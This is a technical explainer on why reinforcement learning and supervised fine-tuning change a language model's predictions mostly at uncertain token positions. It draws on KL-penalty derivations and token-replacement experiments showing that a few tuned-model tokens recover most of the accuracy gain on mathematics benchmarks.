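Comparing models trained from different seeds is a demanding control, because two separately trained models can differ much more than a base model and the version trained from it by reinforcement learning. A closer match would be a copy of the base model with random noise added to its weights, scaled so that its average KL divergence from the original equals the tuned model's. Researchers could then compare the tuned model and the noisy copy at positions where the base model has the same entropy. If the tuned model diverged more than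 the noisy copy at uncertain positions and less at confident ones, that would show that training concentrates changes at uncertain positions more than their small margins explain.

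## Why would training change the uncertain positions most?

Training changes the uncertain positions most partly because the same change in scores alters an uncertain prediction more than a confident one, as the previous section showed. Reinforcement learning adds to this effect because it can reinforce only tokens that the model samples, and a confident model rarely samples an alternative. Base models' confident predictions are also usually right, so they rarely need correcting. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works differently because its training text can contain a different token from the one the model confidently predicts.

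### How softmax favours uncertain positions

Raising one token's score by d multiplies its odds, p / (1 − p), by *e* to the power of d. If d is small, the token's probability changes by about

p(1 − p)d

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) gives the derivative behind this formula. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. With d = 0.2, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.55, while 0.99 rises to 0.992 and 0.01 to 0.012.

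Whether training adds to this effect depends on how far it moves the scores themselves.

### What a KL penalty implies

Suppose a model has to pick one token, and picking token a earns an average reward of A(a). As in RLHF, training maximises the average reward minus β times KL(tuned‖base):

Σ t(a) A(a) − β Σ t(a) log [t(a) / b(a)]

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one token to another brings no gain. The quantity A(a) − β log [t(a) / b(a)] must therefore be the same for every token, which gives

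t(a) = b(a) exp(A(a) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert derives the same formula for whole responses. The optimal tuned model is the base model with A(a)/β added to each token's score.

By the formula in the previous section, the KL divergence from small score changes is about half their variance under the base model's probabilities. Here the changes are A/β, so

KL(tuned‖base) ≈ Var(A) / 2β²

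For two tokens whose rewards differ by D, the variance is p(1 − p)D², which again includes the factor p(1 − p). The rewards must differ for the probabilities to change. If a base model gives similar probabilities to "Perhaps" and "Maybe", and both lead to a correct answer equally often, the variance is zero and the optimum leaves their probabilities unchanged.

The table shows exact results for two tokens, where A/β is 0 for the first token and 1, 3 or 5 for the second:

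| A/β for the second token | Its base probability | Its tuned probability | KL(tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.0097 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 2.09 |

At A/β = 1, the divergence is about 11 times as large at the uncertain position as at the confident one. At A/β = 5, the divergence is larger at the confident position, because the reward is large enough to overturn a confident prediction. The KL penalty therefore leads to more change at uncertain positions only if single tokens rarely make a very large difference to the reward.

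How large a difference is that in practice? Suppose a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. For a token in a longer response, the exact solution replaces exp(A(a)/β) with the average of exp(reward/β) over all the ways the base model might continue after a. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current value of β in open-instruct, an open-source training program. At that value a correct continuation counts about 485 million times as much as an incorrect one, so the incorrect ones hardly matter, and

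t(a) ≈ b(a) × (chance of success after a) / (overall chance of success)

where both chances are the base model's own. A token gains on another by a factor of three if it leads to a correct answer three times as often. To overtake a token with a probability of 0.99, a token with a probability of 0.01 would have to succeed 99 times as often. Most words in a solution probably don't matter that much, since the model can often recover from a poor choice. Formatting is a likely exception. If the checker accepts only answers in a box and the base model is confident about leaving the box out, nearly all the reward depends on changing a confident prediction.

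The formula also limits how much training can change the distribution when the base model is confident and right. If training favours a token that already has a probability of 0.99, the KL divergence cannot exceed −log 0.99, or about 0.01, however large the reward.

### Where real training breaks the assumptions

Many models are trained without the penalty. According to Lambert, the recipes for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 omit it. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has none. The derivation shows only what a penalty would do, so it cannot explain the pattern in models trained without one, such as the DAPO model in *Sparse but Critical*.

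Training also stops well short of the optimum described above. A model at that optimum would almost never give a wrong answer to any problem that its base model solves even occasionally.

The derivation also assumes that training can set each position's probabilities separately, but in a real network all positions share the same weights. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states the usual simplification, which is that a training step on the sampled token doesn't substantially affect the scores of the other tokens. But an update that makes "Wait" more likely in one solution may also make it more likely in thousands of other contexts, including some where it doesn't help. By the softmax argument, these side effects would show up mainly where the model was already uncertain.

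### Reinforcement learning depends on what the model samples

Reinforcement learning ties the model to its base even without a penalty, because the model is trained on text it generates. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives how token scores change after the model samples token y and the response receives an advantage of A. With a step size of η, the score of y changes by ηA(1 − p(y)), and the score of every other token v changes by −ηA p(v).

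Consider two tokens, only one of which earns an advantage. A general formula in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) then gives a change of 2ηA p(1 − p)² in the rewarded token's probability each time the model samples it. Because the model samples it with probability p, the average change is 2ηA p²(1 − p)². In multiples of ηA:

| Probability of the rewarded token | Change when the model samples it | Average change |
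|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0196 | 0.0002 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The average change in a token's probability is about 640 times as large when that probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.01. If the scores changed equally in both cases, softmax would make it only about 25 times as large. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, enters twice because reinforcement learning also changes the scores less where one token dominates. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also finds that, on average, a token's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

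These figures describe a single small step, and the effect changes over training. The probability of a useful token that starts at 0.1 rises slowly at first, speeds up towards 0.5 and levels off near 1. This would fit the finding in *Sparse but Critical* that the largest divergences grew fastest over training. But steady changes of different sizes would also widen the gap between large and small divergences, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in scores.

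*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that the gradient from a sampled token, measured over all the model's weights, is roughly proportional to 1 − p, so improbable tokens dominate the updates. This is consistent with the account above because a model samples improbable tokens mostly where it is uncertain. At position B in the earlier example, where the base probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, 1 − p averages 0.67 over the model's own choices. At position C, where they are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, it averages 0.18. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) likewise concludes that uncertain positions get larger gradients on average.

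Penalties for wrong answers also favour plausible alternatives. *Beyond the Sampled Token* shows that when training lowers the probability of a sampled token, the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the alternative the model already preferred gains the most. This and the sampling effect may explain why, in *Sparse but Critical*, the DAPO model's top token had a probability below 0.01 under the base model at only about 5% of strongly divergent positions.

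Because of clipping, the number of training steps a model takes on each batch of responses can affect which tokens training favours. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one varies more for improbable tokens, with a variance roughly proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability. Improbable tokens therefore hit the clipping limits more often. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, improbable tokens produced the larger gradients while the model was still close to the version that had written the responses. As the model moved further from that version, clipping removed many of those tokens, and more probable tokens then produced the larger gradients.

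### Supervised fine-tuning can contradict a confident model

SFT doesn't wait for the model to sample a token. If the training text contains Y, the model has to raise the probability of Y, whatever it would have written itself. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* gives the squared size of the gradient with respect to the scores as

Σ p(v)² + 1 − 2p(y)

where y is the token in the training text. At position B, a target of Y gives 0.67. At position C, where the model gives X a probability of 0.90, a target of X gives only 0.02, but a target of Y gives 1.70. SFT thus pushes hardest where the model is confident and the text disagrees. The paper itself compares uncertain tokens only with tokens that the model confidently gets right, and so concludes that uncertain tokens dominate SFT.

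Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, studied training tokens that have low probability at positions where the model has low entropy, which they call "confident conflicts". In their example, the label is "truncated icosahedron" where the model strongly predicts "ball". They plotted the entropy and probability of each token and found a clear cluster of these conflicts in SFT data, but not in text the models had written themselves.

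To test whether these tokens do harm, the researchers excluded from the loss every token in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability. This nearly eliminated the decline in general abilities that ordinary SFT caused. They then tried a gentler method, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's entropy over its 20 most probable tokens, divided by log 20, the maximum possible value. The weight therefore ranges from near 0 for a confident prediction to near 1 for a very uncertain one.

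For the main experiment they trained three models on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions by a much larger Qwen3 model. All three had already been through instruction tuning, so the results concern a further round of training. The general score averages tests of knowledge, instruction following and Chinese language understanding:

| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary SFT | Entropy-weighted SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
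| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 |
| GLM4-9B | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |

The weighting kept nearly all the gain in mathematics and avoided between a third and four-fifths of the loss in general ability. Confident conflicts may still be useful for learning, however. When Diao and colleagues dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell to 65.6, below its starting score. Tokens that the model already predicts correctly contribute almost no gradient, so the lost benefit probably came from conflicts. They also warn that their method would hinder training meant to correct a confident error, such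 as an outdated fact.

In *Sparse but Critical*, the SFT model's changes were more concentrated at uncertain positions than the DAPO model's, although the gradient argument implies that SFT should change confident predictions more often than reinforcement learning does. The difference between the two models' texts may partly explain this. Another possible reason is that training tokens that conflict with a confident prediction produce strong gradients but are rare, while SFT makes smaller changes at many uncertain positions, which could then account for more of the divergences measured after training.

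### Leaving out the uncertain tokens instead

*Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* does almost the opposite. It removes two groups of tokens from the SFT loss: the 20% with the highest entropy and the 20% with the highest KL divergence from the starting model. On these tokens, two extra loss terms reward high entropy and penalise KL divergence. This is meant to prepare the model for later reinforcement learning without making it too certain, since a model that always writes the same solution has nothing new to learn from.

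The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 3,000 mathematics solutions. They report accuracy on single attempts (pass@1) and the share of problems that at least one of 32 attempts solved (pass@32). These are averages over four competitions, with the last two rows calculated from the paper's separate results:

| Training | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@32 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
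| Ordinary SFT | 41.0 | 63.3 | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| Masking with both extra terms | 41.7 | 68.4 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| Masking alone | 39.4 | 62.5 | 41.3 | 67.0 |
| Both extra terms on all tokens, no masking | 39.2 | 63.6 | 40.5 | 66.2 |

The full method was best in every column, and its advantage lasted through later training with DAPO on another 43,000 problems. The larger model then reached 51.1% at pass@1 and 78.3% at pass@32, compared with 48.3% and 72.7% after ordinary SFT. But masking alone was worse than ordinary SFT in three of the four columns, so the choice of tokens cannot alone explain the improvement.

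The paper's control, which masked a random 10% of tokens and kept the extra terms, scored 35.0% at pass@1 on AIME 2024, against 45.7% for the full method and 46.3% for ordinary SFT. That is a surprisingly large drop from masking a tenth of the tokens. The control is not a matched comparison, because it masked far fewer tokens than the full method, whose two sets together cover roughly a quarter of the text.

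Diao and colleagues reduce learning at confident tokens, while this method removes it at uncertain ones. Both results can hold, because the first study measured whether a tuned model kept its general abilities and the second measured how well a model could explore solutions to mathematics problems. Neither study measured where the trained model diverged from the original.

### Training on selected tokens in reinforcement learning

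In reinforcement learning, training on uncertain tokens alone can be enough. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO but used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch to update the weights. The models still wrote complete solutions, and the checker still judged only the final answers. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem:

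| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% of tokens instead, its performance dropped substantially. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment controls which tokens provide the training signal. It shows that the signal at uncertain tokens is sufficient for the gains in these models, though predictions may also have changed at other tokens, since all tokens share the same weights.

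Two other measurements fit this account. Wang and colleagues took text written by the finished 14-billion-parameter model and measured the entropy at each position under the base model and under versions saved during training. For each version, they compared the 20% of positions with the highest entropy to the base model's set. The overlap was 98.9% after 16 steps, 93.0% after 160 and 86.7% at the end of training, after 1,360 steps, so the uncertain positions largely stayed the same. Entropy also changed most, on average, at the positions that had been most uncertain to begin with.

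In the same study, the Llama 3.1 8B base model rarely sampled anything worth reinforcing. It got only about 1% of the training problems right and often fell into repetition, so the researchers first had to train it with SFT on 10,000 correct solutions from a Qwen model.

Entropy is still only a rough guide to which tokens matter. Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *GMTS* that a token's gradient rises almost in proportion to its entropy within a single answer. The relationship does not hold between answers, because each token's gradient is also multiplied by the answer's advantage, and clipping can reduce the gradient to zero. They ranked tokens by entropy times this multiplier and trained on the top 20%. On mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, this worked better than selecting tokens by entropy alone, by about 1 to 3 percentage points in mathematics.

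*Sparse but Critical* weighted tokens by divergence instead. It multiplied each token's advantage by

w = 1 + s[σ(α × KL) − ½]

where s sets the strength of the effect. A positive α gives more weight to tokens whose predictions have just changed a lot, and a negative α gives relatively more to tokens whose predictions have barely changed. The KL divergence here is an estimate of the change since the previous version of the model in training, so it doesn't measure the total distance from the base model. Over three runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 42.5% for ordinary DAPO, 45.1% with extra weight on high-divergence tokens and 44.9% with extra weight on low-divergence ones.

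Opposite weightings helped by nearly the same amount, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer high-divergence tokens, although the paper interprets the gains as evidence that a few targeted tokens drive improvement. The gains are also small compared with the variation between ordinary DAPO runs, which the paper reports as ±1.35 points.

### Which explanations have been tested?

The best-tested explanation for why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model is that it trains on the model's own text. Lambert describes an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which training on the model's own text fully accounted for the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT, while training on negative examples made no noticeable difference. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted almost all the variation in how much models forgot (R² = 0.96).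 These results concern the total amount of change, so they don't test the sampling formula's prediction about individual positions.

*Sparse but Critical* tested individual positions in the clipping comparison described in the previous section. The comparison shows that how much training's changes concentrate at uncertain positions depends partly on a setting developers choose. There is no such experiment for the KL penalty.

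Besides running the controls proposed in the previous section, researchers could measure softmax's share of the pattern by comparing the two models' scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the scores moved equally far at confident and uncertain positions, softmax alone could explain why the changes are concentrated at uncertain ones. If they moved further at uncertain positions, as the sampling formula predicts, the training signal would also have contributed.

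## Do the few divergent tokens account for the change in behaviour?

The few divergent tokens largely account for the change, at least in accuracy on mathematics problems. When a base model writes a solution and the model trained from it supplies about 4% of the tokens, the mixture scores almost as well as the tuned model alone. The change can still be large, because each supplied token alters the text from which both models continue. Most of these experiments run the tuned model at every position to decide where it should supply a token.

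### How token replacement works

Token replacement turns the comparison of two models into an experiment. Instead of scoring a finished response, a program has the two models write one together:

1. Give both models the same prompt.
2. Apply a switching rule, which decides which model supplies the next token.
3. Add that token to the text that both models read.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a token marks the end of the response.

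The main model supplies the token by default, and the helper supplies it when the rule says so. Four studies use different pairs of models and different rules:

| Study | Main model | Helper | When the helper steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nudging* | Large base model | Small chat model | The main model's top probability is below a cut-off |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Base model or its tuned version | The other of the two | The JS divergence is above a threshold |
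| Zhang and colleagues | Base model | Its tuned version | The two top tokens differ |
| Shen and colleagues | Small base model | Larger reasoning model | The cross-entropy is unusually high |

If the helper supplied every token, the response would simply be the helper's own. These experiments therefore measure how few tokens the helper needs to supply before the mixture performs like the tuned model. Zhang and colleagues express the result as a recovery rate:

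recovery = (mixture's accuracy − base accuracy) / (tuned accuracy − base accuracy)

### A small chat model guiding a large base model

In *Nudging*, the large base model generates text by greedy decoding, and the small chat model adds a word wherever the base model's top probability is below a cut-off (0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for Gemma 2 and OLMo). Because the chat model supplies whole words instead of tokens, the two models can have different vocabularies. The chat model also determines when the response ends. Each time the program calls it, it generates a few tokens ahead, and if it finishes its response within them, the program keeps those tokens and stops.

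The researchers tested the method on 11 sets of questions covering mathematics, common sense, symbol manipulation and general knowledge, with no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Model family (sizes in billions of parameters) | Large base | Small chat | Large chat | Large base guided by small chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 and 7) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
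| Gemma 2 (27 and 2) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7 and 1) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

In most tests, only about 10% of the tokens came from the small chat model. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4o rated the guided models' answers about as highly as the large chat models'.

Some of the gain comes from getting the base model to answer at all. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the Gemma 2 base model scored 17.7% alone, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 66.8% with the small chat model's help. Alone, it probably could have answered many of the questions correctly but didn't give its answers in a usable form.

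On other tasks, the two models together did much better than either did alone. When asked to join the last letters of several words, the large Gemma base model got 6.7% right and the small chat model 4.7%, but together they got 86.0%, more than the large chat model's 82.0%.

How much the choice of helper matters depends on the task. The paper also paired the same Gemma base model with chat models from other families:

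| Helper | Helper alone, MMLU | Guided Gemma, MMLU | Helper alone, school mathematics | Guided Gemma, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.5 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.9 | 67.0 | 25.5 | 65.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 49.8 | 64.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |

The three helpers were almost interchangeable on general knowledge, which suggests that they mainly supplied a way of answering. In mathematics, better helpers led to better results, so the words they supplied there seem to contribute more than style.

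An alternative called proxy tuning adjusts the large model's distribution at every position. It measures how training changed a small model's scores and adds the same change to the large model's:

new score = large base score + (small tuned score − small base score)

*Nudging* compared the two methods on 200 questions from each set. Nudging averaged 58.0% for Llama 2, 70.9% for Gemma 2 and 42.0% for OLMo, while proxy tuning averaged 53.2%, 61.2% and 36.3%. A large improvement therefore doesn't require changing every prediction. But the many small changes in a large chat model may still be useful, because the comparison didn't test them directly. Proxy tuning takes its changes from a small model, and some of them may be wrong for the large one.

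Nudging has the same limitation. The words come from a different model, so the experiment shows that chat-style words can greatly improve a base model, but not which of the large chat model's own changes matter. Finding that out would require using the tuned version of the same base model as the helper.

### Replacing tokens in both directions

*Sparse but Critical* meets that condition with Qwen2.5-32B and the two models trained from it by RLVR, SimpleRL and DAPO. In the forward direction, the base model writes and the tuned model supplies a sampled token wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold. In the reverse direction, the tuned model writes and the base model supplies those tokens. The table counts only replacements that changed the token:

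| Problems | Tuned model | Direction | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |
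| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | above 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | below 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | above 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | below 4.5% |

DAPO, the stronger of the two tuned models, needed many more replacements in both directions. That fits the earlier finding that its predictions differ from the base model's at more positions.

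On AIME 2025, the mixture with SimpleRL did slightly better than the SimpleRL model itself. The paper suggests that the mixture may avoid some of the tuned model's failures. But the benchmark has only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two percentage points could easily be chance.

The researchers also capped the number of replacements per response, after which the main model finished alone. As they raised the cap, accuracy steadily rose in the forward direction and fell in the reverse direction. Even the first few replacements made a measurable difference, but accuracy never jumped suddenly. The gain therefore seems to come from many choices along the response rather than one decisive token.

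How surprising are these results? The paper proves a limit on how far the mixture can be from the helper. If the rule switches whenever KL(main‖helper) is above a threshold ε, then over whole responses

KL(mixture‖helper) ≤ ε × N

where N is the average number of positions at which the main model keeps writing. A similar result holds for JS divergence. As the threshold approaches zero, the mixture becomes identical to the helper. Forward replacement must therefore eventually reach the tuned model's accuracy, and reverse replacement must eventually fall to the base model's. The two directions are not independent confirmations, because both test whether the models are interchangeable at the positions left alone.

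In the experiments, the mixture matched the tuned model's accuracy without correcting hundreds of small differences. The proof doesn't guarantee this, because with a threshold of 0.03 and 950 positions left alone, its limit is 28.5 nats, which is far too loose to rule out those differences adding up to a large loss.

### The opening word and the later choices

Zhang and colleagues tried to divide the gain into parts. Their method, RL-REPLACE, produces the mixed text described earlier. It uses the tuned model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ, and otherwise samples from the base model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They generated 16 solutions, each up to 8,192 tokens long, for each of 120 AIME problems.

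The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, got 10.00% of the answers right, and its tuned version got 19.32%. RL-REPLACE, with about 4% of the tokens coming from the tuned model, got 18.44% right, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery rate is wide, from 77.0% to 108.6%, because there were only 120 problems.

The result also held on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems, where recovery was 106.6% for the same pair, 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. Recovery above 100% means the mixture did better than the tuned model, here by less than one percentage point.

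RL-REPLACE changes several things at once. It makes every response begin with "Alright", it stops random sampling at about 4% of positions, and it uses the tuned model's choices there. The researchers tested these parts with separate conditions:

| Condition | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the top tokens differ | 14.74% | 51% |
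| RL-REPLACE | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Tuned model alone | 19.32% | 100% |

A single opening word, "Alright", recovered about a third of the gain, although the base model wrote everything after it. The word probably makes the base model continue as if working through a problem aloud. The size of the effect is uncertain because forcing "Alright, I" raised accuracy only to 11.61%, and the base model's own accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across runs.

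The third condition tests whether it is enough to stop sampling where the models disagree. The tuned model identifies those positions, but the base model uses its own top token. This added only 1.5 percentage points to the effect of the opening, about as much as accuracy can vary between runs. Using the tuned model's tokens added 5.2 points, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.6. The choice of token at these positions therefore matters more than whether the base model samples.

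These later replacements always followed an "Alright" opening. They might help less after a different one, which the experiment doesn't test.

### Why forcing "Wait" doesn't work

The tuned model uses "Wait" much more often than the base model does, so a simple explanation of its success would be that it stops to check its work. If that were enough, inserting "Wait" into the base model's text should help. Zhang and colleagues tried several rules that need only the base model:

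| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rule | 10.00% |
| Force "Wait" where the base model starts a section heading after a formula | 4.48% |
| Force "Re", as in "Re-examining", at similar places | 4.32% |
| Force both | 2.29% |
| Raise the score of "Re" by 2 everywhere | 8.54% |
| Force "Wait" whenever it is among the base model's top five tokens | 6.25% |
| Begin with "Alright" and force "Wait" | 0.26% |

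Every rule that forced a word clearly lowered accuracy. Raising the score of "Re" had a smaller effect, within the variation between runs.

Under the top-five rule, 76.7% of responses received no "Wait", but the others often received several. Accuracy was 7.95% in responses with no insertion and 1.81% in those with one to five, and all 282 responses with six or more were wrong. These groups are not directly comparable, because the rule may insert "Wait" more often on hard problems. But the pattern was similar on the 36 problems that the base model could solve, where 26.8% of responses without an insertion were right, compared with 2.0% of those with at least one.

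The tuned model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, so frequent use isn't harmful in itself. But a fixed rule inserts the word whether or not there is anything to check, so it can interrupt a solution that was going well when it adds "Wait" after a heading that marks an ordinary step.

### An overlap check in one solution

Problem 4 of AIME 2025 shows what a well-placed "Wait" can do. It asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

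12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so a pair is a solution if either factor is zero. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the total is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

The base model failed in all 16 attempts. It could factor the equation, but it never checked for overlap, and two of its attempts ended with 118. The tuned model was right in 15 of 16 attempts, and RL-REPLACE was right in 10.

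In one of the successful RL-REPLACE responses, the text reaches the total of 118. The base model's top token there is "###", which would start a new section. The tuned model's top token is "Wait", and the response goes on to check whether any pair belongs to both families. The base model writes most of this check, including the algebra that leaves (0, 0) as the only shared pair. The tuned model chose 84 of the response's 2,085 tokens, and "Wait" appears only once in the response.

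The example suggests that the base model could do the check but didn't start it. One response can't prove that "Wait" was decisive, because the other 83 supplied tokens also shaped the text. A stricter test would return to the total of 118, generate many continuations from "Wait" and many from "###", and compare the results.

Switching to "Wait" does not always lead to a correct answer. In an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, an RL-REPLACE response starts from the assumption that the diagonals lie along the axes. The tuned model then replaces "So" with "Wait", and the continuation includes a valid doubt about that assumption. But the rest of the solution still relies on it, and the final answer is 959 instead of the correct 480. Neither model solved this problem in 16 attempts, alone or in combination.

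### Tokens from a larger reasoning model

Shen and colleagues also let the helper supply one token at a time, but their helper, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, is several times larger than the base models it helps. The table gives average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Condition | 0.6B base model | 1.7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 13.0% | 30.8% |
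| With fewer helper tokens (about 4% and 6%) | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| With more helper tokens (about 13% and 16%) | 52.4% | 62.1% |
| Reasoning model of the same size as the base model | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| The 8B helper alone | 78.1% | 78.1% |

The paper emphasises that the 0.6-billion-parameter base model, with 13% of its tokens from the helper, outperformed the reasoning model of its own size. This comparison favours the mixture, because the helper is a much stronger reasoning model. The mixture closed 25% of the gap between the base model and the helper when the helper supplied 4% of the tokens, and 61% when it supplied 13%. Part of that improvement probably comes from the helper's size rather than its training.

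The experiment provides good evidence that the positions of the helper's tokens matter. When the helper supplied 25% of the tokens at random positions, the smaller base model's accuracy was 26.4%. When the helper instead wrote about as many tokens in one stretch at the start, accuracy was 25.7%. The base model reached 29.1% when the helper supplied only 4% of the tokens, at positions where disagreement was high. A helper-written opening was therefore not enough to match that result, even though strong disagreements are most common early in the response.

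Random placement is a weak baseline, though, because it replaces only a quarter of the high-disagreement tokens, and most of its other replacements fall where the two models would probably have written the same token.

Another test used two models of equal size, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the helper. The helper supplied about 20% of the tokens, which recovered about 91% of the gap in the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts. That 20% is far more than the 4% in RL-REPLACE. One likely reason is that the helper learned to reason by imitating another model's solutions, which changes more predictions than reinforcement learning does. The switching rules also differ, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

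### The effect of a single token

In the experiments described so far, except reverse replacement, the base model wrote most of each mixed response. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, changed one token and let the tuned model write everything after it. The test used school mathematics problems from GSM8K and two models, Meta's Instruct model and the final Tülu 3 model, both tuned from Llama 3.1 8B.

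For each problem, a program found the first disagreement that affected the content of the solution. It then made two versions of the text, one with the tuned model's preferred token and one with the base model's. The tuned model completed both by greedy decoding. The scoring ignored the forced token, so a version could not be marked correct merely because that token was the answer.

| Tuned model | Problems | Tuned model's token | Base model's token | Difference |
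|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1,120 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 3.2 points |
| Tülu 3 8B | 1,243 | 80.9% | 78.4% | 2.5 points |

The confidence intervals run from 0.5 to 5.8 points for the first model and from 0.5 to 4.5 for the second, so both effects are probably real but could be small. For the Instruct model, the difference is about 36 more correct answers out of 1,120.

This is the clearest evidence that the choice of a single token can affect whether an answer is right, because the two versions differ only in that token at that point. It also shows that one token usually doesn't decide the outcome. The tuned model can still produce good tokens after an unhelpful one. A base model is less able to recover, which may be why its accuracy depends so much on continued help.

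### Few tokens, large effects

Replacing only 4% of the tokens changes the whole response. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model's solutions averaged 3,248 tokens. With RL-REPLACE, they averaged 6,217, close to the tuned model's 6,504. Once a supplied token has started a check or a new approach, the base model may write hundreds of tokens it would not otherwise have written.

The effects of changing a few predictions can also multiply. Suppose that solving a problem depends on five choices, and that the base model makes each one correctly 30% of the time. It will make all five correctly in about 0.2% of its attempts. If training raises each probability to 90%, the success rate rises to 59%.

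Crediting the base model with 96% of the work would also be misleading. At those positions the two models have the same top token, so the tuned model would usually have written the same text. The percentage measures how often the models agree, and we can't use it to divide the credit for a correct answer.

The experiments show that the full set of replacements, roughly 250 in an average response, is nearly enough to account for the change in behaviour. They don't show that every replacement is necessary or identify the smallest set that would be enough. Some replacements are probably harmless changes of wording. Correct responses contained a slightly lower share of replacements than incorrect ones, 3.96% against 4.67%.

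The tuned model also contributes more than the tokens it supplies. In RL-REPLACE it reads the entire text and makes a prediction at every step. The program compares that prediction with the base model's before choosing a token, so the tuned model influences the choice even when the base model supplies the token. Because both models run at every step, the method saves no computation. Sixteen attempts at the 30 problems of one AIME take more than seven hours on a high-end graphics processor. In *Nudging*, by contrast, the small chat model runs only when the base model is uncertain. With an efficient implementation, the large Llama 2 model kept 87% of its normal speed.

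The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where the changes occur, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a program could do without the tuned model. They used their gradient-boosting classifier to choose the positions and applied power sampling there. This method repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and favours versions to which the base model gives a high overall probability. Accuracy was 9.84%, practically the same as the base model's 10.00%.

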